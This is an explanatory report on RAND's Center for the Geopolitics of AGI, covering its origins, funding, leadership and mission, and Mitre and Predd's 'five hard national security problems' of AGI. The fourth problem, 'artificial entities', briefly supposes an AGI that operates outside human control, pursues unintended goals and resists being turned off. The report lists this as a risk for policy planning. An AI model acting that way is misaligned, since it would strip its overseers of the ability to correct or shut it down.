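# The RAND Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence: Founding, Mission and Place Within RAND

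## RAND and the center's place within it

The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence is part of RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organization. Its staff study how very capable artificial intelligence could affect national security and relations between states, and how governments should prepare. It grew out of the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which RAND launched in December 2023. RAND reports used the word "center" by October 2025, but RAND still referred to its "initiative" in February 2026, when it posted the webinar by Mitre and Predd (2026), *The Geopolitics of AGI*.

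Joel Predd directs the center. He is a senior engineer who has worked at RAND since 2006 and once ran its Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, a unit on the defense side of the organization, according to the biographical notes in Harvard's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Emma Borden, the associate director, worked in the policy office of the US Department of Defense from 2021 to 2025, including as principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, according to her RAND staff profile, *Emma Borden*.

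### What AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The center's founders use the term in about that sense. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay by Predd and Jim Mitre, now RAND's chief research officer, that opened the initiative's newsletter, described it as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee almost the same wording in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The definition leaves open, among other things, how many tasks make a wide variety and whether the human in the comparison is an average worker or a leading expert.

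Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes robots, since a lot of paid work is manual. Google DeepMind sets no single threshold and grades systems by level, from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people, up to "Superhuman". *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, a research group that tests AI models, also includes a purely financial definition ($100 billion in profits) and an early one from 1997. AGI has been linked to geopolitics for about as long as the term has existed, since the 1997 definition comes from a paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He had in mind machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

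In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort definitions of AGI by the kind of work at which AI would have to equal people. The narrowest definition covers only AI research. The next covers scientific research in general, except for the physical handling of experiments. A broader one covers all cognitive work in the economy, including jobs that depend on unwritten know-how, and the broadest adds physical labor. They think AI may meet these definitions in roughly that order, because progress tends to be fastest where success is easy to check and data are easy to get. If they are right, people using different definitions could disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived.

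That disagreement has already begun. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attempts to supply both, and it shows that scores on a fixed test can depend heavily on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Two months later, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on crisis games, still stated that AGI "remains hypothetical".

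Both camps can be right by their own definitions. GPT-6 Astra arguably performs at a human level across "a wide variety of tasks". It is harder to argue that it meets METR's working definition, under which AI would have to do nearly all work that isn't physical as well as experts do, even on projects that take months.

The center works around the dispute over definitions. Its home page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, lists among its aims an "analytic common ground" that moves past definitions to real-world implications. Mitre and Predd go further, calling the threshold itself "unknown, potentially unknowable". Working around the dispute seems sensible for planning, because a government that faces mass layoffs or a new kind of cyberattack has the same problem whatever the software is called.

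Negele and colleagues judge that AGI, by which they mean AI that equals people at "most economically useful cognitive work", could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. That estimate does not carry over to other RAND publications where the term has a looser meaning.

### RAND and its two kinds of research

RAND, short for "research and development", began as Project RAND, a contract under which the Douglas Aircraft Company studied future weapons for the US Army Air Forces after the Second World War. It became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948. It is based in Santa Monica, California, has about 2,000 staff, and had revenue of $556 million in 2025.

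RAND's research expanded beyond defense long ago. *Leadership*, RAND's list of officers, includes the heads of seven US research divisions. Four cover the Air Force, the Army, national security and homeland security. Another covers health, and a sixth covers education, employment and infrastructure. The center is part of the seventh, Global and Emerging Risks. RAND also has divisions in Europe and Australia.

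The US government supplied $328 million of RAND's $514 million in revenue and other support in the 2024 fiscal year, a little under two-thirds. Much of RAND's government work is done in federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run under long-term contracts with a government sponsor. Analysts at these centers get access to plans and data that ordinary contractors do not see, and in exchange the organization accepts limits on outside interests that might bias its advice. RAND's centers include Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center for the Army, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. Their researchers propose studies, but a study goes ahead only if the sponsor wants it.

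The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has no such sponsor. RAND initiates the center's work itself and pays for it from operating income and gifts, an arrangement it calls self-initiated research. Operating income presumably includes fees from client work, so some government money may reach the center indirectly. However, no agency orders its studies, which matters most for the choice of questions.

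Mitre and Predd built the initiative around the single question of what the US government should do about the possible arrival of AGI. It is hard to think of a sponsor that would have paid for that study in 2023. The Air Force has an obvious reason to fund research on AI in air operations, but no particular department is responsible for planning the whole government's response to a technology that might not arrive. RAND could use its own money to study the question anyway, and bring in economists and philosophers alongside the military strategists.

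The initiative also acted as a client when it and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers collected in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

The drawback of this freedom is that RAND has to find readers for a self-initiated study, whereas a study for a government sponsor already has an official waiting for it. The gifts also raise the question of what donors get in return. RAND says that donors and grantors have no influence over "research findings or recommendations". That wording does not cover the choice of subjects, and it hardly could, since anyone who gives money for work on AGI has already helped to decide that RAND will work on AGI.

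### The Global and Emerging Risks division in 2026

RAND gives this division a very broad brief, "consequential challenges to civilization and global security". In practice that means AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between major powers. On its page about the division, RAND lists six units and their directors:

| Unit | Director |
|---|---|
| Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | Joel Predd |
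| Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Sella Nevo |
| China Research Center | Jude Blanchette |
| Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy | Miranda Priebe |
| Forecasting Initiative | Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo |
| Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition | Nidhi Kalra |

The division also has a group of international chairs. RAND's two lists of what the division contains differ slightly. *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), a RAND press release from March, mentions neither the grand strategy center nor the Pardee Center, but it includes "work on decisionmaking under deep uncertainty", which is probably the Pardee Center's work. Both lists include the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

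Matan Chorev, the head of the division, ranks above Predd. Chorev joined RAND in March 2025 as the division's deputy director and took over on March 12, 2026. He had earlier been principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Mitre, as senior vice president and chief research officer, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive, rank above Chorev. RAND publishes these people's titles but not their reporting lines, so it is a natural inference, not a documented fact, that Chorev reports to Mitre. RAND's leadership list, parts of which were last dated July 2026, shows Chorev, Mitre and Matheny in the same posts.

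Mitre, who introduced the initiative to the public alongside Predd, now oversees research for all of RAND, so the center has a supporter two levels above it.

### Telling the center apart from its neighbors

People most easily confuse the center with RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The two share a history, since the initiative began inside the Technology and Security Policy Center, one of two older centers that merged into CAST in October 2025. CAST's program is more technical. The research areas RAND lists for it include protecting advanced AI systems from attack, the computing power and electricity that AI needs, and the ways AI could help someone misuse biology. Some of CAST's work has little to do with AI, such as its work on the early detection of new pathogens and on "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image biomolecules that might endanger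 all other life.

Roughly, CAST studies what AI can do and how to secure it, while the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies how states might respond. The division isn't exact, because CAST also works on technology policy and on the strategic implications of AI in cybersecurity, which could reasonably belong to either center.

The Forecasting Initiative and the China Research Center are easier to distinguish from the center. The Forecasting Initiative estimates how likely particular events are, while the center uses strategic foresight, which studies several possible futures to prepare decisions without forecasting which one will happen. The China Research Center studies one country. Its topics overlap with the center's because nearly all writing on AGI and security discusses the rivalry between the United States and China, but a paper on that rivalry need not come from the China specialists.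 For example, the AGI initiative commissioned the papers in the Perry World House collection, which deal largely with the American-Chinese race.

RAND Europe is harder to distinguish from Predd's center because a reader could fairly attribute a report by Negele and colleagues, published on December 16, 2025, to either one. The report carries RAND Europe's name but has "the geopolitics of AGI" in its title. RAND Europe is RAND's European arm, with around 200 staff in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and its clients include national governments, the EU and NATO.

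The organizations' own descriptions do not settle the matter. The Centre for Future Generations, the European nonprofit that co-wrote the report, lists RAND Europe as both co-author and publisher on its web page *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. RAND's notice for a webinar the following month, *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* (2026), credits RAND Europe and CAST together.

The front matter is more exact. In it, Negele and colleagues state that they did the research within CAST, and they add in the funding note that CAST and the Centre for Future Generations initiated and conducted it jointly. Three of the eleven authors list CAST as an affiliation, and none lists the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. One of the three, first author Maximilian Negele, has a RAND Europe email address. That probably explains the confusion, since CAST also hires in Europe, and a person can belong to RAND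 Europe by location and to CAST by research program.

The report mentions people close to Predd's center only briefly. Negele and colleagues cite Mitre and Predd on whether AGI could bring a decisive military advantage, and they thank Anton Shenk, who co-wrote the crisis-games report, for comments. Their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report, whereas Mitre and Predd started from what the US government should do. Still, the recommendation alone would be weak evidence of where the report originated, because CAST produced it even though nothing in CAST's list of research areas suggests a hundred-page report on Europe's place in a world with AGI.

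Readers can tell which part of RAND produced a publication on AGI by checking the sentence in the front matter about where the research was done, and then the funding note. The title and cover logo are poor guides. Older publications need one more check because the names changed. In the Perry World House collection, from September 2025, RAND credits "the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative within the RAND Technology and Security Policy Center". Those papers belong to the initiative, and so to the early work of what is now Predd's center, even though the Technology and Security Policy Center became part of CAST.

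## How the center was founded and Jason Matheny's part in it

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, about a year and a half before the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative began. He had long been interested in technological catastrophe, at first from viruses and later from AI as well.

### Matheny's career before RAND

Matheny has degrees in public health and economics, and early in his career he worked on an HIV prevention program in India. While he was there, news broke that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed that someone might eventually recreate the smallpox virus in a basement. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile of the new chief executive, Matheny recalls looking for research on biotechnology and risk and repeatedly finding the name of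 Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He emailed Marshall, who invited him to meet. That was Matheny's introduction to national security.

A few years later he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, to work on detecting biological weapons. He later ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise, where he oversaw a forecasting experiment with tens of thousands of participants, and became IARPA's director in 2015. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to his official *Jason Matheny Biography*. From March 2021 to June 2022 he led policy on technology and national security at the White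 House.

RAND's trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates. His priorities on arrival were to make democracies more competitive, to prevent technological disaster, and to counter what RAND calls "Truth Decay", the shrinking role of facts in public life. To explain the second priority, he said that making a virus from scratch costs about $100,000 while developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion, which gives the attacker a 10,000-to-1 advantage that nobody knew how to fix. He also said he hoped people would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction by at least .00000001 percent.

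### What Matheny said about AI and RAND in 2023

Matheny took these concerns to Congress several times in the first half of 2023. In February, in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he named synthetic biology and AI as two significant threats to national security. In April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that he lost sleep over the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons against which there were no reliable defenses. He thought the most likely source of this danger was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

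His June testimony was more about remedies. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave the House science committee five proposals:

- fund ambitious research on testing AI systems, on designing ones that keep to a set of values, and on controls inside AI chips
- use prize competitions to speed up safety research
- assess risks before training a model, and test it for safety before release
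- give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the resources to carry on its work on AI risk and standards
- make companies report very large computing clusters, training runs and models, and put customer checks and security requirements into federal contracts

He suggested that the reporting rule use thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 computing operations or 100 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). His case for these proposals was partly commercial. He said the United States could lose its lead after a serious AI accident, just as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Safety standards, he said, had helped American aircraft and medicines win customers' trust.

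That same month Matheny gave a nearly two-hour interview to Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, which published it in two parts. In the second part, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, Schneider and Hauser (2023) asked him how RAND explains difficult research on uncertain questions to voters and policymakers. Matheny gave AI as an example of a subject on which researchers are divided. He had been struck by how many leading researchers signed the "Statement on AI Risk", a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. But he said their agreement was shallow, because they would differ on when the danger might come and on whether it would come from cyberweapons, bioweapons, disinformation or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

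Schneider objected that someone who had run forecasting tournaments ought to know better than to defer to experts. Matheny replied that the tournaments had shown that expertise is often found in people without the usual credentials, and that the plain average of many people's forecasts beats a panel of recognized experts talking a question through. Where good forecasts are impossible, he favored policies that would help on several timelines, such as safety testing, better security at AI labs and caution about releasing models openly, since nobody can take a release back. RAND calls this approach decisionmaking under deep uncertainty. The founders of the AGI initiative later started from a similar position, that governments should prepare for AGI even though its timing is uncertain.

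In the first part, ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny described RAND's purpose as practical, saying that people join it because they want to affect consequential decisions. He said that government sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results, and estimated that RAND persuades a sponsor to accept a better question perhaps a third of the time. He said that foundations and some unusually ambitious government projects give RAND at least as much unconstrained money as it had in its early years, although it is a smaller share of the budget. He also relayed Marshall's view that war games had been RAND's most important methodological contribution, ahead of game theory, because they made officials notice their unrealistic assumptions.

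Several of these ideas appear in the center's work, including the interest in games and the use of gifts to pay for research that no agency has requested. But Matheny never mentions AGI in the freely published parts of the interview. When Schneider asked what he would study if he could run his own research group for a year, he chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology, modeled on the controls on nuclear technology. That is closer to the program of today's Center on AI, Security, and Technology than to the program of Predd's center.

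### The new division and the initiative

RAND had created its Global and Emerging Risks division by about late January 2024, and possibly some months earlier. The earliest firm evidence is *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study of whether AI chatbots could help terrorists plan a biological attack. A library catalog credits the study to the division, and RAND featured it in its newsletter of January 25, 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*

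RAND explained the division's purpose in a job advertisement from late 2024, *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*. It wrote that some risks exceed the responsibility of any one nation, "let alone government or department", and called the division a "crossroads" for research from across the organization. Matheny had described the same need to ChinaTalk in June 2023, when he said RAND had to think about subjects that cut across its divisions, including China, technology, and climate and energy. By late 2024 the division had a research center for each of those three, plus the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the division was Matheny's response to this need.

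RAND calls the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center the division's "inaugural centers". The first became the home of the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which Mitre and Predd say they launched in December 2023. The date comes from their essay that opened the initiative's Substack newsletter, apparently in 2025. They had no obvious reason to get it wrong, but an essay written more than a year later is weaker evidence than an announcement from the time.

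The initiative was not prominent within the division at first. The 2024 job advertisement lists four research centers and seven centers for research methods that the new associate director would help oversee. It does not list the initiative or a center for AGI, although the initiative was almost a year old by then. Presumably RAND counted the initiative as part of the Technology and Security Policy Center.

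### How the initiative became a center

The center's home page gives no founding date, and any announcement of the founding by RAND is hard to find, so the date has to come from RAND's descriptions of the group in other documents.

On September 24, 2025, Perry World House released the papers on the AGI race that it had commissioned with RAND. The RAND front matter still placed the initiative within the Technology and Security Policy Center, which merged with the Meselson Center on October 1 to form CAST. By the end of October, RAND reports carried the name of the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

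So the center most likely dates from around October 1, 2025. RAND could have made the change somewhat before September 24, because front matter can be weeks out of date when a report appears. The job advertisement makes a date before late 2024 unlikely.

RAND probably made the initiative a center because of the merger, though this is only an inference from the dates. The merger eliminated the initiative's host, so RAND had to either put it inside CAST or let it stand alone. In its newsletter about the merger, RAND described two centers joining forces and did not mention that a third might be leaving. The newsletter's lead item was an article, with Mitre among its four authors, on six ways AI might contribute to a war and why it probably would not. RAND presented the article as work from the two merging centers, so it was still publishing research on the geopolitics of AI under the old arrangement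 when it announced the merger.

The word "initiative" remained in use after the change. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, a report on a crisis game by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), used it on October 14, 2025. RAND still used it in February 2026 for the webinar by Mitre and Predd, but gave the center's full name a month later when it announced Chorev's appointment (RAND, 2026). RAND may have used both names loosely for the same group, or it may think of the initiative as a program that the center runs. Either way, the name on a single document is poor evidence of exactly when the center began.

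### Who paid for the work

The division publishes a list of 19 philanthropic supporters. They include Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple are also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Another supporter is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Audacious Project, are better known for general philanthropy. RAND lists these donors for the division as a whole, without amounts, so the list doesn't show which of them funded work on AGI.

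In three notices, Open Philanthropy describes gifts to RAND "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny, or in nearly those words, and says where he sent the money. The notices are *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, and *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes the same gift as the first notice, so that gift should be counted only once.

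| Gift | Amount | Where Matheny directed it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several initiatives, including a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new China research center, and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| Listed under 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |

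Those three gifts total $19 million, and Open Philanthropy also mentions other support from April 2023. The October 2023 gift arrived two months before the AGI initiative started. The initiative isn't among the gift's listed uses, but the list is incomplete, and the research fund could easily have covered it.

Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. It chose him, already knowing his priorities well, and gave him discretion over which projects to fund. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of that think tank's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

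### How much of this was Matheny's doing

Matheny could have spent the $6 million elsewhere at RAND, but he gave it to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which housed the initiative. This is the best evidence that he directly helped the initiative, but the money came after July 2024, too late to pay for the launch. The center also had plenty of other work to spend it on, and Open Philanthropy's notice includes no breakdown.

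Staffing is weaker evidence. Jeff Alstott, the founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center, had served at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). Matheny had also worked at both. Mitre led the Global and Emerging Risks division until he became chief research officer in January 2026, and Matheny publicly praised the promotion when RAND (2026) announced it. Matheny told ChinaTalk that "personnel is policy" and that hiring and promotion were among the most important decisions a leader makes. By that standard, the promotion of Mitre, one of the initiative's two founders, suggests that Matheny approved of the founders' work. But Mitre had also spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Department of Defense and led the writing of the 2018 National Defense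 Strategy, so RAND had other good reasons to promote him.

Other evidence suggests a smaller role. Mitre and Predd wrote that "we" launched the initiative, and they did not mention Matheny. In June 2023, Matheny described an organization where most researchers pick their own projects with little direction from above, and said his changes had not required him to "give orders from the mountaintop". Chief executives often describe their organizations that way, but his description is consistent with an initiative that two senior researchers came up with and Matheny then supported.

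Matheny certainly helped create the conditions for the center. He raised flexible funding, and under him RAND set up a division dedicated to technology and catastrophic risk. The available documents do not establish whether he proposed the initiative or decided that it should become a center.

### The dispute over donors and the executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on those requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relayed the story. Politico also linked Matheny and Alstott to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most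 good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* broadened the accusation, arguing that people with effective altruist ideas were gaining influence across the US government. It put Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million. It relied on Politico for its account of RAND's role in the order, so it does not independently confirm that story.

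Some evidence supports the claim about influence. The order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the number Matheny had suggested to Congress in June. But he suggested it publicly, so officials could have taken it from his testimony without further help from RAND.

Advising governments is RAND's job, so critics need to show that donors shaped the advice, not just that RAND had influence. The $15 million was about 4 percent of RAND's annual revenue, which ChinaTalk put at roughly $350 million in 2023. But it mattered much more to new programs without a government sponsor, which might not have existed without it. Matheny feared engineered viruses before he joined IARPA, long before Open Philanthropy funded anything at CSET or RAND. The Washington Examiner, though critical of these ties, concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them. That is probably what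 happened here, which answers the charge that donors bought RAND's conclusions but not the broader complaint that rich donors' concerns get extra attention in Washington.

The leaders of the House science committee, three Democrats and three Republicans, raised a different issue in a letter to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute on December 14, as the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) announced. They worried that the institute might fund outside organizations without enough transparency, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). RAND is the kind of organization that could have received such money, but the complaint was about how a federal agency would award grants, not about private gifts to RAND.

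In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz objected to the Biden administration's practice of borrowing AI staff from universities and think tanks. In a letter that named Moskovitz, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, he suggested that such fellows might serve their funders' interests. Ben Buchanan of CSET, one of the people Matheny had brought into the White House this way, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and that both Biden and Trump had used the same hiring authority. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

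RAND defends its independence by citing general rules. In a footnote to the June 2023 testimony, it listed quality review of its research, staff training and project screening to avoid conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure, open publication, and naming the funders of published research. Matheny told ChinaTalk that RAND takes no direction on what an analysis should conclude. These protections are sensible for published studies but less relevant to the dispute over the executive order, which was about advice to officials. RAND notes in the same footnote that even testimony to Congress "is not a research publication". Disclosure also has limits when the donor list covers a whole division.

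None of these criticisms was aimed at the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. The initiative began in December 2023, after Biden had signed the order, so it could not have helped write the order. But it belonged to the center that Alstott directed, which Open Philanthropy's gifts later supported. Someone who distrusts those donors has reason to ask the same questions about the AGI work, but would need separate evidence that the donors had influenced it.

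## The center's mission and the argument behind it

RAND says the center's mission is to help "decisionmakers understand, anticipate, and prepare to navigate" what AGI could mean for national security and geopolitics. This mission does not commit the center to speeding up AGI development, slowing it down or helping any country develop it first.

RAND used nearly the same words in the front matter of *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The main difference is that the 2025 version lists "governments, businesses, and civil society" as those who might act on the center's ideas, while RAND's current page lists "government and private sector decisionmakers". The change probably means little, because the same page still includes the role of civil society among the newsletter's subjects. The current version also adds research and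 gaming to the center's methods, where the older one mentioned only bringing experts together.

Both versions name the same subjects: whether the capabilities people expect from AGI are feasible and would work, what their use would mean at home and abroad, and what policies could respond to them. Each question builds on the one before. If someone claims that AGI could find all of a rival's missile submarines at once, computer scientists can ask whether that is possible. If it is, strategists can ask what a country that feared losing its submarines would do, and officials can then decide what to spend on the problem. In practice the order is less neat, because leaders may react to a capability they wrongly believe is possible.

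The latest work on domestic effects is Sytsma's November 2026 report, which draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Participants had to say what the country would need in a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and control over the technology might all collapse.

### The argument for planning now

In their newsletter essay, Mitre and Predd argue that AI that can replace or exceed human abilities is "a technically credible possibility", but that nobody knows when it will arrive, what technology will produce it or what its effects will be. If it arrives before anyone has thought it through, they warn, the United States and humanity will be "intellectually bankrupt" at the worst possible moment. Their conclusion, mostly implicit in the essay, is that the government should start working out its response now. Mitre made this explicit in his Senate testimony, where he urged the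 national security community to plan for AGI.

This is much like the case for buying insurance. Preparing for AGI is justified if AGI is plausible enough and could do enough harm to an unprepared country, even if it isn't likely. Predd made a similar argument in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, *RAND’s Joel Predd*, and added that AI is advancing faster than people's capacity to govern it.

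"Technically credible" is a modest claim, and by December 2026 few people in the debate would dispute it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, although its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasts can be wrong, and Negele and colleagues gave a range of 2030 to 2040 only a year ago. But even that slower estimate falls well within the period for which defense ministries normally plan.

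In RAND's Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon objects that accepting AGI as credible does not make every power attributed to it credible. He compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, no defense is worth planning, and the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it immediately.

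Fearon therefore suggests some limits on what AGI could do. It could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing coins in private. It could not reliably forecast whether a particular war will break out, because too many invisible interactions affect the result. Even if it designed a brilliant weapon, people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organizations and train soldiers. Robots might shorten some of that work, but Fearon's general point that analysts have to argue for each capability separately still holds.

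The same collection shows how uncertain the timing is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, assumed that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect it before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed it would take 15 to 30 years.

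Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that the United States can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and they expect policy to develop through crises. They therefore partly accept the objection that a government that knows so little will prepare for the wrong thing. They propose that it write contingency plans beforehand and build the capabilities those plans would need, which is more modest than "plan for AGI" suggests and easier to defend.

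In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) support this argument with recent events that each upset a president's foreign policy: the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They write that officials could have foreseen many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. The examples show that surprises are common and damaging, but they are weaker evidence that a plan would have helped, since governments also ignore plans or write bad ones.

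The claim that being unprepared would be very harmful is plausible, but officials who spend time preparing for AGI have less of it for pandemics or Taiwan. One response is to start with measures that make sense however AI develops. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible national strategies and identifies several such "no-regret" steps. Mitre and Predd also expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries even if it never reaches AGI, in which case much of the preparation would still be useful.

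Talk of AGI can also alarm a rival, which is a less obvious risk. Mueller advises a country that leads the race to avoid overselling AGI's military potential, because a worried competitor might act on the claims. This is awkward for a center whose job includes describing what AGI could do in a war. Careful studies of what would not work probably help as much as warnings do.

The center can plan for crises without settling on a definition of AGI, but some plans require one. For example, a threat to act when a rival gets close to AGI works only if someone can decide what "close" means.

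Mitre and Predd's decision to begin with the US government is also open to question, since private companies build the most advanced systems and the effects would be worldwide. The government is RAND's most important audience and has powers that companies lack. But a plan that depends on what happens inside an AI company needs that company's cooperation, and a plan for avoiding war needs some idea of what Beijing would accept. The later mission statements, which include businesses, fit the problem better than the original question did.

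### The five hard problems

Mitre and Predd published their main account of the dangers in February 2025, in a paper called *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre's testimony the following month, under the same title, summarizes the problems:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
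2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by favoring forces that search over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. The country that adopts AGI best might gain more than the one that invents it.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons. Knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but AI agents could help with some of the practical tasks too.
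4. Artificial entities. An AGI might operate outside human control, pursue goals its designers did not intend and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability. Countries and companies racing toward AGI might misjudge one another and start a conflict, even if the technology turns out to be less powerful than they feared.

Mitre suggested that the Defense Department use the list to check whether its next National Defense Strategy was ready for AGI. It works well for that, because a strategy that deals with only one of the problems will look incomplete. It is less suitable as a list of everything that could go wrong. Mass unemployment, for example, does not fit easily under any of the five problems, though the center has since studied economic disruption in its games.

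Fearon would put more effort into empowered nonexperts and, to some extent, instability than into wonder weapons and systemic shifts, which he considers too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He says he has no considered view on artificial entities. He also thinks the problem of empowered nonexperts should include propaganda, since AGI could help small groups spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together.

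The problems are harder to solve together than separately because, as Mitre stressed at a June 2025 talk, reducing one risk could unintentionally make another worse. The clearest example comes from a crisis game that Predd, Chessen and Smith described, in which China might reach AGI before an American company. How participants judged the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Those measures might protect the United States from a Chinese wonder weapon but could make the fifth problem worse.

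Kreps favors openly available models partly because outsiders can audit them, which would help rivals understand what each side has, but a terrorist could download the same models.

A RAND mathematical model of the race represents part of this problem as each country's choice of whether to accelerate, given the advantage it expects from being first and the risks it sees in going faster. Such a model can show which strategies look best under different beliefs about the size of the advantage and the risks, but it cannot establish how large they are. Contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree on that question.

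### Does a race to AGI make war more likely?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. States in that position tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the early nuclear era. A faster and more visible move to AGI would shorten this period. She also expects AGI simulations to help leaders foresee how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rivals that used similar simulations might misread each other less often.

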